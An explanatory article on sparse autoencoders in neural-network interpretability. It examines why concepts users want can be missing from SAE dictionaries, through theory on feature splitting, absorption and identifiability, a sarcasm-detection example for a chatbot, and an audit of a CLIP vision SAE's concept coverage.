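# Are the concepts users want missing from sparse autoencoder dictionaries?

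## What it means for a concept to be missing from a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, such as a language model or an image recogniser. They use it to split that activity into parts, called latents, that a person can interpret. Many latents match things people have words for, such as a bridge, a language, or an error in code. Researchers watch latents to see what a model is responding to, and turn them up or down to change what it does.

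SAE training uses no labels, so nobody specifies which concepts the latents should match. An SAE can have hundreds of times more latents than a user has concepts and still lack the concepts that user wants. Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025) raised this problem in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* after auditing an SAE with 65,536 latents. How serious the problem is depends on what "lack" means, because several different faults look alike to someone searching a list of latents.

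### Activations, neurons and directions

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. At each layer, its state for one piece of the input, such as a word fragment or an image patch, is a list of numbers called activations. If the list has d numbers, the state is a point in d-dimensional space. In some layers each number is the output of one neuron, and the obvious way to read the state is to find out what makes each neuron fire and name it accordingly.

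Individual neurons in language models often respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) builds on two hypotheses that would explain the mixing. The linear representation hypothesis holds that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, and that the more strongly the concept is present, the further the activation lies along that direction. The superposition hypothesis adds that networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions. A space of d dimensions can hold at most d mutually perpendicular directions, but many more that are nearly perpendicular. Because nearly perpendicular directions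 overlap slightly, measuring one concept also picks up a little of the others. This interference does little harm as long as few concepts are present at once. A neuron is one axis of this space, and many concept directions may have a component along it.

Researchers now disagree about how much neurons mix concepts. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread the early examples and that most neurons in current language models have one main job. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, take a similar view in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026) but accept that some neurons are polysemantic. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap look at what a neuron adds to the output instead of what activates it, and find that it rarely adds two unrelated concepts at once. If this view holds up, part of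 the original reason for using SAEs no longer applies, but anyone who already relies on an SAE would still need to know which concepts are in it.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE leaves the neurons aside and looks for directions. It has two halves. The encoder turns an activation x, with d entries, into a code z with M entries, where M is usually much larger than d. The decoder turns z back into an approximation of x, written x̂. The baseline version in Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, is:

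z = ReLU(W_enc (x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The W's are matrices and the b's are constant offsets, and training adjusts all of them. Each entry of z is one latent. Column i of W_dec is the decoder direction of latent i. The latent adds this vector, scaled by z_i, to the rebuilt activation. The decoder directions together form the SAE's dictionary, whose size is M.

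Copying x through a wider layer would be easy and would reveal nothing. What makes the code informative is sparsity: on any one input, only a few entries of z should differ from zero. The classic training loss puts a price on activity:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ z_i

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, sums the latents' values, and λ sets the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity. Templeton and colleagues multiply each z_i in the penalty by the length of its decoder direction. Without that factor, training could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking every z_i and lengthening the decoder directions to compensate. Gao and colleagues replace the penalty with a TopK rule, in which the encoder keeps the k largest entries of z and sets the rest to zero. Their loss is the squared error alone.

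A toy example shows the trade-off. Suppose an activation has two entries and the SAE has three latents, with decoder directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), which track praise, complaint and sarcasm respectively. The encoder uses the same directions, and all offsets are zero. A sarcastic review produces the activation x = (1.3, 1.5), whose dot products with the three directions are 1.3, 1.5 and 1.98. A TopK rule with k = 1 keeps only the largest, so z = (0, 0, 1.98), and the decoder returns 1.98 × (0.6, 0.8), or about (1.19, 1.58). The squared error is about 0.02.

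The code (1.3, 1.5, 0) would have rebuilt the activation perfectly. But with an L1 penalty and λ = 0.1, that code has a loss of 0.1 × 2.8 = 0.28, while the one-latent code has a loss of 0.02 + 0.1 × 1.98, or about 0.22. Training therefore favours the sparser code despite its small error. Repeated over billions of activations, this pressure pushes latents towards representing recognisable, separate things, but it does not work for all of them. Some latents end up never firing on any input. Researchers call these latents dead and the others alive, and an SAE with many dead latents has fewer usable latents than its size suggests.

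### How latents get their names

Training produces a numbered list of unlabeled directions. To name a latent, someone has to look at the inputs that activate it and work out what they share. Bricken and colleagues did this by hand for a sample of latents. They drew examples from each latent's whole range of activity, since a latent can seem to represent a single concept in its strongest examples but a mix of concepts in weaker ones.

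Nobody can read millions of latents this way, so a language model usually names them. In the basic method, described by Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) in *Position*, the model is shown texts on which the latent's activation is high and texts on which it is low, and it names the concept that the high-activation texts share. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) scores each label by having the labelling model use it to predict whether the latent fires on unseen texts. The score is the share of correct predictions.

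*Concepts from Representations* (2026) applies the same idea to images, using a model that can interpret pictures to summarise the images that score highest on a latent. *Discover-then-Name* (2024) instead uses CLIP, a model that places images and words in one shared space. It names each latent by comparing its decoder direction with the positions of words from a large vocabulary.

Peng and colleagues use "concept" to mean a characteristic, described in ordinary language, that an input may or may not have. The concept set is the list of concepts a user wants, and neither training loss above contains it. A user can supply the vocabulary for the naming step, but the directions are already fixed by then, so a better vocabulary changes only their names. A large dictionary makes it more likely that a given concept has a latent but does not guarantee it. An SAE's coverage is the share of the concept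 set that it is judged to represent. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing whether the test required a matching label, a latent that separates labelled examples, or a latent that changes the output.

Concept bottlenecks are the supervised alternative. Developers choose the concepts and train one unit of a layer to match each, so that the model's prediction has to pass through those units. This requires either labelled examples or another model whose judgements can replace labels. Every chosen concept has its own unit, though the unit may track it poorly. The method cannot find concepts the developers did not choose. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) treats sparse autoencoders and concept bottlenecks as solving the same mathematical problem, writing activations as combinations of concept directions, under different constraints.

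### Five situations that look like a missing concept

Suppose a company wants to detect sarcasm in messages to its customer-service chatbot and keep sarcasm out of the bot's replies. An engineer loads an SAE for the chatbot's language model, searches the labels for "sarcasm", and finds nothing usable. The engineer cannot tell from the search alone what has gone wrong.

The model may not represent sarcasm. A small model may treat "Great, another delay" as sincere good cheer, in which case no SAE trained on its activations can recover the concept. The engineer can check this with a probe, a simple classifier trained on labeled examples to read a concept from activations. The engineer collects sarcastic and sincere messages, records the activation x for each, and fits a weight vector w and a constant c so that w·x + c is high for the sarcastic ones. If the probe does no better than chance on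 new messages, the concept is probably not linearly readable at that layer. It may be readable at another layer, so the engineer should try several. If the probes fail at all of them, the options are a more capable model, further training of this one, or a separate sarcasm classifier that works on the text.

If the probe succeeds, some trace of sarcasm is in the activations. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) places this finding near the bottom of its scale of claims, because a property can be readable without the model using it. Still, the finding suggests that the SAE may have lost the concept when encoding x as z. The decoder never rebuilds an activation exactly and always leaves a remainder, which is about (0.11, −0.08) in the toy case. If sarcasm shows up mainly in the remainder, a probe can read it from x but not from the rebuilt activation x̂.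 The concept is then missing in the strict sense, meaning that the model represents it but no latent or small group of latents tracks it. The engineer can bypass the SAE and use the probe as the detector. The labelled messages also yield a direction to steer with, such as the average activation on sarcastic messages minus the average on sincere ones. Training another SAE, or adding a latent for sarcasm under supervision, takes more work.

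Several latents may also share the concept. For example, one might fire on sarcastic product reviews, another on mock congratulations and a third on eye-rolling about politics, with none labeled "sarcasm". In Templeton and colleagues' terms, each of these latents is specific, because sarcasm is present when it fires, but not sensitive, because it doesn't fire on other kinds of sarcasm. Bricken and colleagues found that their main latent for Arabic script did not fire on a common prefix meaning "the", but another Arabic latent did. Such gaps can come from feature splitting, where a larger SAE replaces one broad latent with several narrow ones, or from feature absorption, where a general latent stays at zero on cases that a more specific one has taken over. A combination of latents can also represent the concept. If we remove the sarcasm latent from the toy SAE and allow two latents to be active,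 the praise and complaint latents together reconstruct the sarcastic review exactly, though neither means sarcasm by itself. In all these cases, the engineer can fit a probe on a handful of latents and treat them as a group, for detection and perhaps for steering. If the group needs dozens of latents, there is little reason to prefer it to a probe on the raw activations, and the concept is missing for practical purposes.

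A bad label is the easiest fault to fix. A latent may track sarcasm well under the name "enthusiastic praise" because all the texts the labeller saw were gushing. Scoring the labels does not reliably catch this. Gao and colleagues recall a unit that fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", where an explanation covering every use of "stop" still scored well. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) also reports wrong automatic labels on latents that were the best predictors for particular classification tasks. The engineer should therefore ignore the names, run the labelled messages through the SAE, and rank the latents by how well each separates sarcastic messages from sincere ones. The top-ranked latent should then be tested on a second set of messages, because with tens of thousands of candidates and a few hundred examples, some latent will look good by luck.

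The remaining situation appears only when the engineer tries to change the bot's replies. Steering with an SAE means overwriting a latent's value while the model runs, decoding, and passing the altered activation to the later layers. Changing latent i from z_i to a chosen value α shifts the rebuilt activation by (α − z_i) times the latent's decoder direction. In the toy case, raising sarcasm from 1.98 to 5 adds about (1.81, 2.42). To suppress sarcasm, the engineer would hold the latent at zero. Sometimes the replies stay just as sarcastic, or change in some unrelated way, even though the latent accurately tracks sarcasm in what customers write. Training does not rule this out because, as Bricken and colleagues point out, their SAE is trained only on activations, not on how a direction affects the model's output. Later layers may make little use of the direction, or it may represent other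 concepts as well as sarcasm.

The company can use this latent to flag sarcastic messages, but not to remove sarcasm from the model's replies. To find a latent that does remove it, the engineer can search for latents by their effect on the output. *From Input to Output* (2026) helps with this search by giving each latent two descriptions, one of the inputs that activate it and one of its effect on the output. If the search fails, a steering direction computed from labelled examples may work, and so may an instruction in the prompt to be sincere.

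## Why training for reconstruction can leave a concept out: the theory

A concept can be missing even when training works correctly. The dictionary has a fixed number of latents, and training puts them wherever they lower the loss most.

### What a latent is worth

Take the L1 loss from the previous section, with decoder directions of length one. Suppose a concept occurs on a fraction p of inputs, always with strength a and with no other concept present. On those inputs the activation is a·d, where d is the concept's direction and the offset is zero. If no latent points along d, the SAE rebuilds nothing there and the squared error is a². If a latent does point along d and takes the value z, the loss on each of those inputs is

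(a − z)² + λz

This is smallest at z = a − λ/2, where it equals λa − λ²/4. The latent therefore saves a² − λa + λ²/4 each time the concept occurs. Averaged over all inputs, its value is

V = p(a − λ/2)², for a above λ/2

At or below that strength the concept is not worth a latent however common it is, because the penalty outweighs the better reconstruction.

If a = 2 and λ = 0.5, representing the concept lowers the loss by 1.75², or about 3.06, each time it occurs. For a concept found on one input in a million, that lowers the average loss per input by about 3 × 10⁻⁶.

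The same latent could refine a common concept instead. Suppose that praise occurs on one input in a thousand, again with strength 2, and comes in two equally frequent variants, one for products and one for people. They differ by ±0.2 along a direction perpendicular to d. A single praise latent misses that difference, which adds a squared error of 0.04 per occurrence. Two latents, each pointing at one variant, remove this error. The variants are slightly longer than 2 (√4.04, or about 2.01), which adds about 0.005 to the penalty. The net saving is 0.035 per occurrence, or 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ averaged over all inputs. That is more than eleven times the saving from representing the rare concept, and either choice takes one extra latent. Training that reaches the minimum will therefore split praise first. The rare concept would have to occur on about 11 inputs in a million to save as much.

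The numbers are only illustrative, and the derivation assumes that other active concepts are perpendicular to d or absent, that no existing latent covers part of d, that the encoder recognises the concept perfectly, and that training finds the minimum. A TopK SAE has no λ, but the concept's strength still matters because a new latent is active on an input only if its activation is among the k largest. In both cases p is the concept's frequency in the data used to train the SAE. For the company that wants to detect sarcasm, the frequency of sarcasm in its customers' messages matters only if the SAE was trained on those messages.

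*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) applies similar accounting to a whole dictionary. If every concept is either present or absent, with equal strength, the best use of N latents is to give one to each of the N most frequent concepts. Templeton and colleagues observed roughly this ordering by frequency in practice.

Whether a dictionary leaves out a concept also depends on how the concept relates to the latents already in it. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) works out which concepts an optimal L1 dictionary can leave in its reconstruction error. A concept can stay there if it varies widely while each latent is off. This fails for "labrador" if the dictionary has a "dog" latent. Labradors never appear without dogs, so the loss falls when the "dog" latent includes some of the labrador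 direction. The dictionary then partly represents labradors without having a latent for them.

### Feature splitting

If a dictionary is enlarged to capture rare concepts, some of the extra latents will represent variants of common ones, which is called feature splitting. In one example from Bricken and colleagues, a smaller dictionary had one latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, while a larger dictionary had separate latents for its digits, its letters and encoded ordinary text.

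Dorrell finds that splitting can continue almost without end under an L1 penalty. Suppose two latents with perpendicular directions reconstruct an input using the values 3 and 4, for a penalty of 7λ. A new latent pointing straight at that input reconstructs it with the value 5, for a penalty of 5λ. With enough latents, the optimum therefore has one active latent per input. Inputs on the same ray from the offset can share a latent, and inputs within λ/2 of the offset need none. A latent that fires on a single sentence lowers the loss, even though nobody would have listed it as a concept.

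Mild splitting does little harm, because anyone who needs the broad concept can use the narrower latents together. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found one latent for tokens (words or word fragments) starting with a lower-case "l" and another for those starting with a capital "L". A probe on both latents detected "starts with L" clearly better than a probe on only one.

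A high penalty on active latents has the opposite effect. *HiPACE* (Zhang, 2026) considers an SAE whose loss includes a fixed penalty λ for each active latent, whatever its value. Suppose a text mentions k kinds of fruit, each differing from the general fruit direction by an amount α. Separate latents for each kind add a penalty of kλ and leave no reconstruction error. A single fruit latent adds a penalty of only λ but leaves an error of kα². When λ exceeds α²k/(k − 1), the single latent gives the lower total loss, so the SAE learns a latent for "fruit" but none for "apple" or "pear".

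Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, 2026) give reasons to think that broad concepts lost to splitting can reappear in larger SAEs. Their theory assumes a limit on the number of active latents per input but no penalty on how active they are, which removes the incentive in Dorrell's example. If the limit matches the number of concepts in an input, a large enough SAE should have latents that track both a broad concept and its narrower versions. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two models that turn texts into vectors, and tested them on word prefixes, places and species. At every level of these hierarchies, average recovery was best at one of the two largest sizes.

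In one of their cases, the latent for words beginning with "a" became less accurate as the dictionary grew, then improved again. The dip disappeared when they allowed the smaller SAEs as many active latents as the largest. So a larger dictionary and a looser limit on active latents are worth trying before concluding that an SAE family lacks a broad concept.

### Feature absorption

Chanin and colleagues prove that feature absorption, in which a broad latent fails to activate on some inputs it should cover, can lower the loss. Suppose "starts with S" and the word "short" are represented by perpendicular directions, both with strength 1. If each has its own latent, the token "short" activates both, and their activations add up to 2. If the "short" latent's decoder direction is instead the sum of the two directions, the "starts with S" latent can stay inactive on that token. The reconstruction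 is identical, but the activations total only 1, so the loss is lower. If decoder directions must have length one, the total is √2, which is still less than 2. This works because "short" never occurs without "starts with S".

They checked the argument on artificial data built from four concepts, each represented by a direction perpendicular to the others. When the concepts occurred independently, an SAE with four latents recovered them all. When one concept could occur only together with another, the broader concept's latent stopped firing on examples that contained both. Dorrell's more general result is that in an optimal L1 dictionary, no latent fires only while another is active. An SAE for the language model GPT-2 small followed this rule on the kind of text it was trained on, with no violation among 14 million pairs of latents. On code and on French or German Wikipedia, some pairs broke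 the rule.

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in a real language model using a concept with indisputable labels, the first letter of a token. They prompted Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, with a few worked examples and then a token whose first letter it had to name. They trained a probe for each of the 26 letters on the activations at that token, keeping a fifth of the tokens for testing. They took SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection with dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, and picked the latent whose encoder direction was closest to each probe. They scored latents and probes by F1, which is high only if a detector catches most true cases and raises few false alarms. No SAE's latents scored as high as the probes.

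In one SAE, latent 6510 looks like a detector for "starts with S", with an F1 of 0.81, but it does not fire on "short". Instead, latent 1085 fires on "short" and other forms of the word. Latent 1085's decoder direction is only about a fifth as aligned with the "S" probe as latent 6510's, but the latent fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the "S" direction. Setting latent 1085 to zero damaged the model's ability to name the letter far more than zeroing any other latent. When the researchers first removed the "S" component from latent 1085's direction, zeroing the latent had no significant effect, which shows that the model was relying on the "S" information in the latent for "short".

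They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more frequent in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active latents per input. Their count is probably too low, since it includes only cases where the main latents don't activate at all and one other latent dominates. It also covers only layers 0 to 17, because in later layers the model has already moved the letter information to another token.

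*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) questions whether these latents ever stood for letters. The paper examined 36 SAEs for the same model and, for each letter, took the most selective latent that fired on at least 70% of the letter's tokens. That latent's tokens roughly coincided with the letter's in only 5% of cases. The latent for "b" also fired on "getBean" and "listBox", and is better described as "b near the start". About half of the tokens that activated the absorbing latents did not begin with the letter. On this account, absorption often comes from overlap between concepts whose boundaries in the SAE differ from the ones people use, and cases where one concept sits entirely inside another, as "short" does inside "starts with S", are a special case. On either account, someone who uses latent 6510 to find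 words starting with S will miss some.

### Concepts that take up many latents

Some concepts have more structure than the single directions discussed so far. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) plotted activations from the language model Llama 3.1 8B and found the days of the week arranged in a loop and temperatures, ages and colours on other curved shapes. They call such shapes manifolds. The model also uses them, because moving an activation gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday changed the model's output smoothly.

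An SAE can represent such a shape in two ways. In the first, which Bhalla and colleagues call capture, a small group of latents spans the space that contains the whole shape. All of them fire on every day, and their relative values encode which day it is. The group represents the day of the week, but no single latent in it represents Wednesday. In the second, each latent covers one stretch of the shape, so a search for "Wednesday" may succeed while a search for "day of the week" finds only fragments. Bhalla and colleagues prove that capture is possible if reconstruction is good, a group of the right size spans the shape's space, and decoder directions overlap little enough. In practice they found a mixture, with some regions covered by several redundant latents and others by overly narrow ones.

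Tiling also takes latents away from other concepts. In the model of Michaud and colleagues, L_i(n) is the loss that remains when concept i has n latents, and training minimises the sum of p_i L_i(n_i) for a fixed total number of latents N. Suppose p_i, the frequency of the i-th most common concept, is proportional to i^−(1+α), and each L_i falls as n^−β. If β is larger than α, the number of concepts with at least one latent grows in proportion to N. If β is smaller, it grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, ten times as many latents would represent only about 5.4 times as many concepts. In one simulation where only the most common concept was a manifold, an SAE with 100 million latents represented only 3 million concepts.

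It is unknown whether real SAEs waste latents on this scale. When Michaud and colleagues trained small SAEs on points around a circle, extra latents kept lowering the loss until there were dozens of them. But when the points also varied in their distance from the centre, as the strength of a real concept might, the SAEs did not tile the shape with latents, and extra latents soon stopped lowering the loss. The researchers don't know how concept frequencies are distributed in real models or which kind of shape is typical, so they leave the question open.

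### Many dictionaries, the same activations

Even without these pressures, good reconstruction would not guarantee the right concepts, because different dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations equally well. In that case the data do not determine which dictionary is correct, a problem called non-identifiability.

Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, give an example of a network with two possible states, u and v, each occurring half the time. There could be two equally common concepts, one that always produces u and one that always produces v. Or one concept could be present three-quarters of the time, producing u in two-thirds of those cases and v otherwise, while a second concept is present the rest of the time and always produces v. The activations would be the same either way. But if the network is in state v, we can be certain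 which concept is present in the first case, while in the second case both concepts are equally likely.

An SAE adds assumptions about sparsity, which narrow the range of possible dictionaries under the right conditions. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg assume that every activation is an exact combination of at most K out of M concept directions, and that the inputs cover a rich range of these combinations. They also assume that the directions are distinct enough that the combination can be recovered from the activation. Then any dictionary of this kind that has fewer than M latents and reconstructs every activation exactly must use at least 2K latents on some input.

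A second theorem covers real dictionaries, which have fewer than M latents and reconstruct inexactly. It guarantees a latent for every concept whose frequency exceeds a constant times the combined frequency of all concepts outside the m most frequent, where m is the number of latents. The theorem assumes that the SAE allows K active latents, that its loss is within a constant factor of the lowest possible, and that no concept always accompanies another (a separate theorem covers nested concepts). If frequencies fall as the inverse square of rank, the guarantee covers only a number of concepts proportional to √m, which for 65,536 latents is 256 times an unknown constant. In the paper's simulations, SAEs recovered far more concepts than the theorem guarantees.

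*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that two training runs must arrive at nearly the same dictionary and codes if reconstruction error is low on almost every input and the latents active on any two inputs, taken together, have nearly perpendicular directions. The latents must also vary in strength and be active in varied combinations. Separate latents for "Labrador" and "dog" would break the last requirement, because "Labrador" never occurs without "dog".

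Standard SAEs reconstruct activations imperfectly and can learn different latents from one run to the next. Nelson and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on the small language model Pythia-160M, and these left about 17% of the activations' squared length unexplained. When they matched latents across two runs, only about 40% of the latents active in either run on a given input were active in both. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review of interpretability research, still describes identifiability as a persistent problem for SAEs. Because runs disagree, a concept's absence from one SAE is weak evidence that it is absent from another, though the disagreement does not prove that any particular concept is missing from either run's SAE.

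Training can also fall short of the best possible SAE. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, built artificial activations from 256 known directions in a 64-dimensional space, with some concepts nested so that they occurred only alongside others. All 200 SAEs in the main experiment reconstructed the activations almost perfectly, so reconstruction error alone would not have revealed that none of them recovered the full set of directions. Even in the best setting, only 3.6% of directions had a close match on average. No SAE merged two nested concepts either, although the minimum of the loss is known to do so in the simplest case. Instead, the codes had at least ten times as many active latents as there were concepts present. These were basic L1 SAEs without later refinements, and about eight concepts were active at once, so better-designed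 SAEs may do better.

### Detecting, separating and approximating a concept

In the results above, a concept is a direction or a shape. Zhang and colleagues instead treat it as the set of inputs it applies to, which is closer to what a user can label. They ask whether some group of one or more latents is active together on exactly those inputs.

Detection, the weakest form of success, requires the group to be active on every case of the concept, though it may also be active on many other inputs. Separation also requires that the group is never fully active on any other input in the data. Approximation measures how closely the group's region matches the concept's, including for activations outside the data. A group that separates sarcastic from sincere reviews may still fire on legal contracts if the data contained none.

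Whether the latents of a ReLU SAE can separate a concept depends on geometry. A single latent fires on one side of a flat boundary. Suppose a model represents temperature along a straight line from cold to hot. One latent can separate "hot" from the rest, but not "lukewarm", which has other temperatures on both sides. Two latents can separate "lukewarm" if one fires on everything warmer than cold and the other on everything cooler than hot, because only lukewarm inputs activate both. No such group can separate "extreme temperature", because latents that all fire at both ends of the line also fire in the middle. In general, a group can separate a concept only if no outside case lies within the concept's convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all its cases. A probe could still recognise extreme temperatures by accepting either a "hot" latent or a "cold" one, but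 the definition of a group does not allow this.

Dictionary size is rarely the limit here, since 65,536 latents give about 2.1 billion groups of one or two. But the theorems show only that suitable latents could exist if the encoder's weights were chosen freely, and training may not find them. When Zhang and colleagues trained SAEs on image and text data with 15 labelled classes, 13 classes got their best ReLU score from a group of latents. For tench, a kind of fish, using five latents instead of one raised F1 from 0.45 to 0.77. Across both SAE types, however, 12 of the 15 classes got their best score from a single TopK latent. A TopK latent is active only when it is among the k largest, so the region of inputs that activates it can have a more complicated shape than one side of a flat boundary. A user who tests only single latents may therefore report a concept as missing when a small group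 would have detected it, especially in a ReLU SAE.

### What the theory leaves open

Dorrell's conditions describe optimal L1 dictionaries for any activations, but the recovery guarantees assume that activations are sums of a few concept directions, or at least of a few simple shapes. Dorrell considers it unclear whether neural networks represent information this way. If a model represents "refusal" as neither a direction nor a simple shape, the recovery guarantees do not apply to that concept, whatever the size of the dictionary.

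The engineer also can't use these results to predict which concepts on a particular list will be missing. To apply the value formula to sarcasm, the engineer would need to know how often and how strongly sarcasm appears in the SAE's training data, as well as the value of every other use for the same latent. The engineer could roughly estimate the figures for sarcasm with labelled examples and a probe. But the other uses include all the concepts and variants that nobody has listed, whose value can't be estimated this way, so the engineer has to test the trained SAE.

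## Counting labels: how much of a concept list a vision SAE covers

One way to test a trained SAE against a concept list is to give every latent a name from the list and count how many of the names get used. Kulkarni and colleagues did this with five lists and present the counts as evidence that the concepts users want are often absent. The method requires no labelled images, so anyone can repeat it with their own list, but the counts depend heavily on how the latents are named.

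### The SAE and the lists

The audited SAE is for CLIP, which uses one network to map images and another to map text into a shared space. Kulkarni and colleagues took activations from layer 22 of the image network as it processed photographs from ImageNet, which sorts images into 1,000 object classes. Each activation has 1,024 entries, and the SAE has 64 times as many latents, or 65,536.

The training recipe comes from *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik and colleagues, 2025). It allows about 20 active latents per activation and uses a Matryoshka design, in which latents form nested groups and each group has to reconstruct the activation on its own. Each group contains the smaller ones, and the largest is the whole dictionary. With the recipe's default proportions, an SAE of this size has groups of 4,096, 12,288, 28,672 and 65,536 latents.

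A shortage of working latents did not cause any concepts the audit found missing, because only 4 of the audited SAE's latents were dead. Two SAEs of the same size that Kulkarni and colleagues trained without nesting had 52,965 and 56,899 dead latents.

Two of the five lists describe what is in ImageNet pictures. One comes from VLG-CBM, a method for building concept bottlenecks, and includes phrases as specific as "white wing tips" and "short tufted tail". The other comes from DECIDER, a method for detecting when an image classifier fails. A third list, from the Broden image collection, names colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. The last two are the 3,000 and 20,000 most common English words.

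### How CLIP-Dissect names a latent

The names come from *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022), a tool designed for neurons in image networks. It needs a set of images, which can be unlabelled, and a list of concepts.

First, CLIP turns every image and every concept into a vector. The dot product of image i's vector with concept m's vector measures how well the concept fits the image. These products fill a table P with N rows and M columns.

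Next, the same images go through the network under study. For an SAE, this gives each latent k an activation profile, a list of how strongly it fired on each of the N images.

The last step compares each latent's profile with each column of P. Cosine similarity, the obvious measure, works badly here. It is high when two lists of numbers rise and fall together. Oikarinen and Weng tested it on the output neurons of an image classifier, where the right name for each neuron is the class it stands for. With the 1,000 class names as the concept list, cosine similarity gave the right name for 15.9% of neurons. They suspect it gives too much weight to images that barely activate the neuron.

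Their preferred measure, soft-WPMI, looks only at the 100 images on which the latent is most active. It first converts each row of P into probabilities:

p(m | image i) = exp(10 P_im) / Σ_n exp(10 P_in)

The sum runs over the whole concept list, so the probabilities for one image add up to one. The fit between concept m and latent k is then a product over the 100 images:

F_k(m) = Π_i [1 − w_i + w_i p(m | image i)]

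The weight w_i expresses how confident the method is that image i is a true example of what the latent responds to. It falls from 0.998 for the top image to 0.97 for the hundredth. Because the weights stay below one, a single unsuitable image cannot reduce the product to zero. The score compares this fit with the concept's average fit across all latents:

s_k(m) = log F_k(m) − log (average of F_j(m) over all latents j)

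Because of the second term, a concept scores highly only if it fits this latent's images better than it fits most others. Otherwise, a concept that suits almost any photograph would become the name of many latents. On the classifier test, soft-WPMI picked the right name for 95.0% of neurons.

Each latent gets the concept that scores highest for it. Kulkarni and colleagues measure coverage as the number of concepts that at least one latent received, divided by M.

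### The five counts

The table shows their results in order of list length. The last column divides 65,536 by the number of labels in use.

| Concept list | Concepts | Used as a label | Coverage | Latents per label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broden | 1,197 | 1,153 | 96.3% | 57 |
| Common words (short list) | 3,000 | 1,857 | 61.9% | 35 |
| VLG-CBM | 4,729 | 3,445 | 72.8% | 19 |
| DECIDER | 7,827 | 4,333 | 55.4% | 15 |
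| Common words (long list) | 20,000 | 5,596 | 28.0% | 12 |

The paper's headline figure, that the SAE fails to represent 27–45% of concepts, covers only the VLG-CBM and DECIDER lists. Kulkarni and colleagues stress these two because the SAE was trained on ImageNet and might be expected to represent what is in those images. The introduction to their shorter workshop version applies the same range to "user-defined concepts" in general. Across all five lists, the share of unused concepts ranges from 4% to 72%.

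All five rows describe the same SAE, with the same latents, but the number of labels in use rises from 1,153 with the shortest list to 5,596 with the longest. Coverage on this test therefore depends partly on the list.

### A small example

Suppose an SAE has four latents and a user has six concepts. The scores below are invented.

| Latent fires on | dog | canine | stripes | zebra | beach | justice | Label |
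|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.01 | dog |
| Anything striped | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.01 | zebra |
| Beaches | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.02 | beach |
| No clear pattern | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | justice |

The count is four out of six, with "canine" and "stripes" unused. But the first latent tracks canines as well as it tracks dogs, and the second tracks stripes, so the count leaves out two concepts that have a latent.

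Two other concepts count as covered but should not. The second latent fires on shirts and awnings as well as zebras, so it is a poor zebra detector. The fourth detects nothing in particular, and it was labeled "justice" only because every other score was even lower.

By a stricter standard, the SAE represents dog, canine, stripes and beach, which is also four out of six. The percentage is right because the errors cancel, but two of the six concepts are wrongly marked missing and two others are wrongly marked covered. Someone who needs one particular concept therefore can't use the total to determine whether the SAE represents it.

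A minimum score of 0.16 would remove "justice" and lower the count to three. It would not recover "canine" or "stripes", because in each case another concept scored higher on the same latent. Deleting "canine" from the original list would raise coverage from 67% to 80% with the SAE unchanged.

### Concepts that the count misses

The same thing probably happens in the real audit. For the repair method described later, Kulkarni and colleagues kept about 30,000 of the latents and added a trained unit for each VLG-CBM concept that did not label any of them. The added units include "canine", "trees" and "building". ImageNet has 118 dog classes, so it would be surprising if none of the 30,000 latents responded to dogs. More likely, those latents were labeled with breed names or other phrases from the list. As in the sarcasm example, a user who searched the labels for "canine" would find nothing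 and would be wrong to conclude that the SAE has no latent for it.

Longer lists make this more common because they contain more near-synonyms and more phrases at different levels of detail. Feature splitting could also contribute. If an SAE has a separate latent for each breed, each may get a breed name, so the broad word isn't the best label for any of them even though they track it as a group. Kulkarni and colleagues mention that splitting may be linked to low coverage but leave this for future work.

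CLIP's mistakes also hide concepts. Oikarinen and Weng report that their tool tends to name an object that often accompanies a pattern instead of the pattern itself. It gave the label "zebra" to a neuron that was probably detecting stripes and "underwater" to one that was probably detecting blue, and it missed that a third responded to white backgrounds. Each such mistake can take a label away from the right concept and give one to the wrong concept.

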